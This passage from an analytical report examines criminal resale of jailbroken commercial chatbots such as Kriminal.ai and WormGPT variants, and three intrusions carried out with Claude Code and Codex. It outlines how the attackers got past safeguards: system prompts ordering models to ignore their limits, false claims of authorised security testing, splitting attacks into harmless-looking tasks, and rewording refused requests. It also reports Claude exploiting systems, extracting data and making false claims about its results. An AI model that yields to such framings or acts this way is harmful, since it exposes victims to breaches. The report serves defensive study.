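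Maor nevertheless calls Trim's story "a blueprint that the entire criminal underground is beginning to follow". One seller isn't enough evidence for that, and Cato benefits when its customers are alarmed. Other services are better evidence of how common the arrangement is.

### Grok under other names

Kriminal.ai is a subscription chatbot for criminals on the open web, with a login page and five price tiers. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published on 19 August 2026, presents good evidence that it uses a jailbroken model through another company's API, although its operators advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown is the business security arm of Malwarebytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

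ThreatDown's researchers read the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers and found a list of the operators' suppliers, with xAI's Grok as the main engine for all conversations. They also asked the chatbot which model it ran on, and it answered Grok 4. It then output its hidden instructions, which are sent with every request and tell the model to ignore its limits.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the link to Grok as confirmed because two separate methods, questioning the chatbot and examining the code, identify the same company. They don't agree on the version, since the code lists models from the Grok 3 series. ThreatDown itself gives the chatbot's answer little weight, because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. The code is more convincing because it links each supplier to the page where the operators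 pay their bills, and the operators had no obvious reason to plant evidence against their own advertising.

The code also lists Claude as an option for long documents, but the researchers found no sign of how the operators got access, and the chatbot didn't confirm it. SecureWorld therefore treats Claude's role as less certain. For specialist tasks, the operators rent Llama 3.3, an open-weight model they could have run themselves.

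Kriminal's operators claim more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified either number, but if both are accurate, users have sent about eight messages each on average. At the advertised price of ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840. The operators may have earned more than that, because subscriptions cost from $12.99 to $99 a month and some customers may have paid for messages they never sent.

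Cato had found similar services a year earlier under the name WormGPT. The original WormGPT, released in June 2023, ran on GPT-J, one of the old base models that were never trained to refuse. It closed that August, on the day the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind it, but other sellers kept using the name. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) got access to two later versions. He got each to write a phishing email and a program to collect login details from a Windows computer, so these products did at least part of what their sellers promised.

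Replies to Simonovich from one version, advertised in February 2025, identified Grok as its underlying model. The system prompt instructed Grok to bypass its own safeguards. The other version, from October 2024, had a system prompt with an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Its replies also included technical details that match the design of Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Simonovich thinks the seller probably also retrained Mixtral on criminal material, but he offers no direct evidence.

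The Mixtral version's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. That shows interest in the product, though members may not have paid for anything. Simonovich names no victims of either version. His closing advice to companies is almost entirely about using Cato's products.

### The market in 2023

Sellers were already repackaging commercial models in 2023. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious applications of language models from that year. Of these, 198 were publicly accessible chatbots on two ordinary hosting platforms, and only 14 were commercial services. The researchers found the 14 by searching 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums.

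All but two of the 198 chatbots ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which partly reflects which models the platforms offered. The 14 services are better evidence of what sellers chose for themselves. The researchers obtained nine of them and identified the models behind seven, in three cases with a classifier that compared the services' answers with those of known models. The other two relied on jailbreak prompts for a model the researchers didn't identify.

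| Model behind the service | Services | Answers containing code that compiled | Still working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with OpenAI's safeguards | 3 | 5%, 22% and 67% | 1 |
| OpenAI's older Davinci models, which seldom refused | 3 | 52%, 57% and 65% | 0 |
| An uncensored version of Llama 2 | 1 | 21% | 1 |

Lin and colleagues call the Davinci models uncensored, but OpenAI kept their parameters private and could withdraw the models at any time. Only one of the seven services ran on an uncensored model that anyone could download, and it produced usable code much less often than the Davinci services. Results varied enormously among the three GPT-3.5 services, which suggests that the seller's jailbreak mattered as much as the model.

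The best GPT-3.5 service appears to have adapted a jailbreak that was already public. The researchers also found that public jailbreaks could produce output very similar to that of the paid services. A seller who can copy a working jailbreak doesn't need to develop one on a surrogate. Whoever wrote the public versions might have used a surrogate, but the researchers didn't trace where those versions came from.

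The researchers tested 22 compiled programs that were supposed to exploit two specific software flaws, and none worked. In a separate test, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of those that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 came out. Current models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of what a service could produce in 2026.

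The original WormGPT took in $28,325 in cryptocurrency between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The researchers paid for access but never received it, and forum users reported the same. Two other services also took the researchers' money and delivered nothing. WormGPT's revenue is therefore poor evidence that anyone used it, especially since payments continued for a month after it closed.

In March 2024, 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, but only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained still worked. Counting advertisements would therefore have overestimated the market.

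The researchers then looked for the services' output in real attacks and found none. They could easily have missed it, because they compared the phishing emails with only 71 real ones and looked for exact copies of the malicious code, even though a language model usually writes something different each time.

### Few signs of satisfied customers

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reached similar conclusions from a much larger collection of forum posts. They work at three British universities and, unlike Cato and ThreatDown, have no security product to sell. They drew 97,895 AI-related discussions from an archive of cybercrime forums, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the sample to July 2026.

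They found many advertisements for criminal chatbots and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether the chatbots were useful. Sellers regularly announced new models until late 2024. Most people who did use AI preferred mainstream products, and those with programming skills mainly used them for routine coding. Beginners got little help from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts.

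Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) cautions that the most capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open discussions. Forum posts are therefore more reliable evidence of what ordinary buyers and sellers want.

### Why sellers rent a guarded model

Forum users who want their own unrestricted model complain about its quality. Check Point Research found estimates that a good private setup costs $5,000 to $50,000 and that training takes three to twelve months, along with warnings that such models often make things up. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point Research is part of a security company, but this seller had no reason to flatter commercial AI vendors. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* adds that sellers of criminal chatbots often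 scam buyers, which also pushes people towards legitimate models.

Renting also suits a small business with unpredictable demand, because a seller who rents Grok pays only when a customer sends a message. Trim priced a server for his last-resort model at $3 an hour, or $2,160 for a month of continuous use. At Kriminal's ten cents a message, a seller would need to sell 21,600 messages a month to cover the server, more than the total that Kriminal advertises.

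Stolen access can reduce the cost further. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a trade in stolen AI accounts and hijacked access keys, which let criminals use a commercial model at the victim's expense. The victim loses money even if the model never gives a harmful answer, and may also lose confidential files stored in the account. Criminals with stolen access need a jailbreak only if the model refuses a request.

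### When the vendor responds

A seller who depends on a commercial model can lose the service suddenly. According to Hughes and colleagues, jailbreaks usually last a few days to a week. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich said xAI could in theory recognise the sellers' system prompts and revoke their access, though he expected a "cat-and-mouse game". Mistral can't revoke access for someone who runs Mixtral on a private server.

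Public sellers are easier to catch this way than attackers who keep a jailbreak private. Kriminal adds the same text to every request, so a vendor that recognises the text can block all of Kriminal's customers at once, whichever accounts the operators use. The vendor can get the text by becoming a customer, much as the researchers did. The company that runs the model receives every request in full. This weakens ThreatDown's argument that Kriminal is resilient because each supplier sees only part of the operation, though that may be true of the companies that host the site and process its payments.

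Sellers can adapt by changing the jailbreak, which is easier when they sell access to a chatbot instead of the jailbreak itself. Buyers don't normally see the jailbreak, so the seller can replace it without telling them. The system prompt of the Grok-based WormGPT changed within days of Simonovich's first look at it, and the new version was written to stop the chatbot from disclosing the prompt. Sellers can also switch to another model, as long as they have a jailbreak that works on it.

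New jailbreaks seem to be getting harder to find for some models. On forums observed by Check Point Research, users who asked for Claude jailbreaks learned that the easy public ones were gone and that developing new ones was expensive because Anthropic kept closing accounts. Sellers still claim to have working jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports offers on Telegram for Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models, but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had suspended both by then, so the lack of offers may not mean much.

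Vendors can also shut down a service without meaning to. All three services in the 2023 sample that used Davinci models stopped working after OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

The service that ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2 was still working that March, and no vendor could shut it down. But its customers could have downloaded the same model for free and can now choose from thousands of others, so a seller of uncensored models can charge for little besides convenience.

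## Intrusions that began on the production model

Cato and ThreatDown found sellers of jailbroken models but no victims. Three intrusions made public between November 2025 and June 2026 appear to have had victims, and in two of them researchers recovered the attacker's own prompts. All three attackers mainly used Claude and told it much the same lie, that they were doing authorised security testing. The published records don't show any of them practising on a weaker model first, but most of those records come from places where such practice would leave no trace.

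### The Mexican breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into Mexican government networks using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Israeli start-up Gambit Security announced the case in February and published a technical report in April. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a small group. Hackread's summary of the April report, *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, describes a single hacker.

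Gambit's researchers were testing ways to observe hackers online when they came across the attacker's publicly accessible conversations with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026). The attacker had told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws. Claude balked at an instruction to delete logs and answered, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written manual, after which it cooperated. Gambit estimates that the whole process took about 40 minutes.

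Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), based on a separate reading of files from the attacker's server, also describes early refusals, a false claim of authorised testing and repeated changes to the story. These changes didn't give the attacker a universal jailbreak. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* quotes Gambit's finding that Claude kept questioning or refusing some requests throughout the campaign. The attacker reworded those requests and carried on.

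The attacker sent 1,088 prompts over the entire operation. They led to 5,317 commands, about five per prompt, and Claude Code ran roughly three quarters of all the commands sent to the government's computers. Most of the prompts must have been ordinary instructions to an agent that was already cooperating, so the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* misreads the figure when it reports that the hackers needed more than 1,000 prompts to get past the safeguards.

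Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and helped to extract the data. The attacker chose the targets, although not always in advance, and sometimes asked Claude where else to find government identities. The attacker also used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, then gave those reports to Claude. As with Trim's product, no jailbreak transferred between the two models.

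### What the agencies say

Gambit reports that the attacker breached nine government bodies and took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million identities. An early Security Affairs article, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, reports breaches at ten agencies and a financial institution. Several agencies denied to Bloomberg that anything had happened.

| Body | Reported breach | Reply to Bloomberg |
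|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | Access to 195 million taxpayer records | Its access logs held no evidence of a breach |
| National electoral institute | Breached, no details given | It had identified no breach in recent months |
| State of Jalisco | Control of its servers, including 37 database servers | Denied it, and said only federal networks were affected |
| Monterrey's water utility | Office network compromised | It detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
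| Mexico City's civil registry | 220 million civil records | None |
| States of Mexico, Michoacán and Tamaulipas | Breached | None |

The water utility's reply does not rule out a breach, because Smart Water Magazine's *Cybersecurity firm Dragos finds AI models helped attackers* dates the compromise to January 2026, after the period the utility described. The article also reports that the attacker tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment. Dragos, a specialist in industrial security, gave this part of the case a second examination at Gambit's request. Its *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

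The tax authority's denial is harder to assess. Attackers can delete logs, so finding no trace of an intrusion in them is weak evidence that none happened. But Oasis describes one set of files only as "potentially related to a tax administration environment", and nobody has publicly matched the stolen records to the authority's own. The claim about the electoral institute has the least public support. The institute is not on Gambit's February list of stolen records or Oasis's list of targets, though neither list is presented as complete.

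The 195 million taxpayer records can't all belong to different living residents, because Mexico has about 130 million people. They may include companies, dead people and duplicates. If the 150 gigabytes contained only taxpayer records, each would average about 770 bytes, or a short paragraph of text. Compressed files could hold more. The attacker may also have had access to far more data than they copied.

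Gambit stood to gain from a dramatic story, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. It claimed in its February post that no investment in prevention could have made the attack impossible, which suits a company that sells recovery planning. According to Hackread, its researchers later concluded that simple measures, such as updating old software and dividing up networks, could have stopped the hacker. The recovered files are good evidence that a serious intrusion took place and that Claude did much of the work, but they don't show conclusively how much data each agency lost.

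### The replies from Anthropic and OpenAI

An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude still refused some demands after the campaign had begun. The company investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts and said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had additional protection against misuse.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools refused to comply. According to the fuller statement in the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's models refused "other attempts by the adversary". The refusals therefore needn't have included the analysis of stolen data, and the statement needn't contradict the 2,597 reports. A request to summarise a server's configuration looks like routine technical work, so GPT-4.1 may have complied without any jailbreak.

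In their published statements, neither company says it noticed the campaign before Gambit got in touch. The attacker averaged only about 22 prompts a day, which may have made the activity harder to distinguish from a programmer's normal use.

In Anthropic's account, the second and third of the three stages happened on the same system at almost the same time. The attacker refined the jailbreak on Claude and used it to attack victims through Claude. There is no sign that they tried a weaker model first, and they had little reason to if 40 minutes of trial and error was enough.

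### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic found the earlier campaign itself. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but named no victims.

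The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Claude didn't see the wider purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted data by its value to intelligence services. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack or deciding what data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude sometimes made false claims, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public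 information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it reported.

Anthropic detected the group's activity in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long, with several operations per second at its peak. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to look for the same attacker on their own systems. Only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the campaign, so outsiders could not check the company's account. The digest contrasts this with the Mexican case, where researchers had the attacker's files.

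The criticism doesn't settle whether the campaign happened, but it weakens the more precise claims. Anthropic doesn't explain how it reached its estimate of 80% to 90%. It argues that the speed of the requests proves the AI was working autonomously, but ordinary software can also send several requests a second, and the group had written software to do that. Anthropic's report includes no confirmation of the intrusions from victims and no review of the logs by outside experts.

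The report also doesn't explain how the operators prepared. It describes carefully written prompts and established personas that worked, but not how many versions failed first. Someone must have developed and tested the software that ran the attacks, perhaps on Claude, an open-weight model, or both. Of the three attackers, this well-funded group with custom tools is the most likely to have practised in private, and its case has the least public documentation.

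### The amateur and the 14 companies

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS described a far less capable attacker. A friend of the group had found an intruder attacking other organisations from their server, and copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recovered sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The files described breaches of at least 14 companies.

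The attacker presented every request as part of an authorised red-team exercise. Across those sessions, OALABS counted nine policy-violation alerts from Claude and one from Codex, so at most about one session in a hundred triggered an alert. After most of these alerts, the attacker got what he wanted by rewording the request. OALABS's researchers also triggered several alerts while doing legitimate work, using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs.

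The attacker who used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies needed little skill. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes prompts full of typing errors and instructions as vague as "recon this". *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes OALABS's finding that Claude worked out the rest, from researching exposed services to writing the code that exploited them. Claude also ranked the companies by how much ransom their stolen data might bring. The attacker found it harder to make money, and an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

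The attacker had copied his Claude installation from a software developer's compromised server. If he also used the developer's account, his requests would have followed months of harmless work on websites, which might have made them look less suspicious to Anthropic. He revealed his identity by asking Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it.

His false claim seems to have worked almost from the start, perhaps because it needs no practice. Security testers truthfully make the same claim every day, and OALABS doubts that even people can reliably tell an authorised test from a crime. He could have practised elsewhere, but that explanation is less simple, and someone this careless seems unlikely to have run private trials to avoid detection.

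OALABS adds that a less restricted model, such as the open-weight Kimi, could probably have done the same work. Kimi would then have replaced Claude rather than served as a surrogate for developing jailbreaks against it.

### What the logs leave out

A developer's logs begin with an attacker's first request to that developer. If someone tests prompts on a private computer for a month and then opens a Claude account, Anthropic sees only the activity on that account. The company acknowledges this limit in its GTG-1002 report, writing that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". But it also suggests that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models, though its own data can't show this.

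Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse. It found all of them through their use of Claude, so the sample can show what people do on Claude but not what share of them had prepared on another model. The sample also leaves out anyone whose misuse went unnoticed, which might well include attackers who arrived with a finished jailbreak.

Logs from attackers' own machines cover more, though they have a similar bias. Cisco Talos collects prompt logs that criminals have accidentally exposed. It says programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the computers that run them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports, based on this research, that hackers of all skill levels mostly use closed models. But those programs mainly run commercial models, so their logs would come mostly from closed models even if many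 attackers also ran open ones.

How much the absence of evidence matters depends on the chance that practice would have left a trace. Let $q$ be the probability, before looking at a record, that an attacker practised on a local model, and $d$ the chance that the record would show it. If the record shows nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 50%. A vendor's logs can't show local practice, so $d$ is zero and the probability stays at 50%. Files from a server the attacker used only for attacks might have a 20% chance of showing it, and finding nothing in them would lower the probability to 44%. A complete search of the attacker's own computers might have a 90% chance, and finding nothing would lower the probability to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the GTG-1002 report provides almost no evidence about whether there was a first stage, while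 the two sets of recovered files provide a little.

One item in the Mexican files, the manual the attacker gave Claude, might come from an earlier stage. Hackread reports that it was 1,084 lines long but doesn't say who wrote it. Writing it in the 40 minutes before Claude cooperated would have required about 27 lines a minute, so the attacker more likely had it already, copied it or got a language model to write it. An uncensored model could have written it, but that model would have been a surrogate only if the attacker had also tested the manual on it.

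### Evidence that could settle the matter

The attacker's seized computer would be the best evidence. Investigators could look for an open-weight model, saved tests and drafts of the jailbreak, and check whether they predate the first request to the commercial system. The model alone would prove little, since criminals use uncensored models for many other jobs. The drafts would have to match the prompts in the vendor's logs. Police would also need to find all the attacker's machines, or the records of any company that had rented one to the attacker.

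The pattern of refusals is a weaker clue. An attacker who fails, rewords the prompt and then succeeds, as in Mexico, is evidently learning on the production system. The attacker may still have practiced on a surrogate first, because a jailbreak that worked there but failed to transfer would produce the same early refusals. In that case, though, the surrogate would have contributed little to the success.

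An attack that works at the first attempt more strongly suggests earlier testing if it is long, unusual and closely fitted to the model's safeguards, because few people could write one without testing it. But the attacker might have tested it through another account or on another vendor's model, or bought it on a forum. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes the findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. If vendors compared full records, they could rule out practice on each other's models, leaving fewer explanations for a successful first attempt.

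In these three cases, nobody reports a gibberish suffix, which would point to an open-weight surrogate. All three attackers relied on a false story in ordinary language. They couldn't have tested it on an uncensored model, which would have complied without it. They could have rehearsed it on a weakly aligned model, but would still have had to find out whether it worked on Claude.
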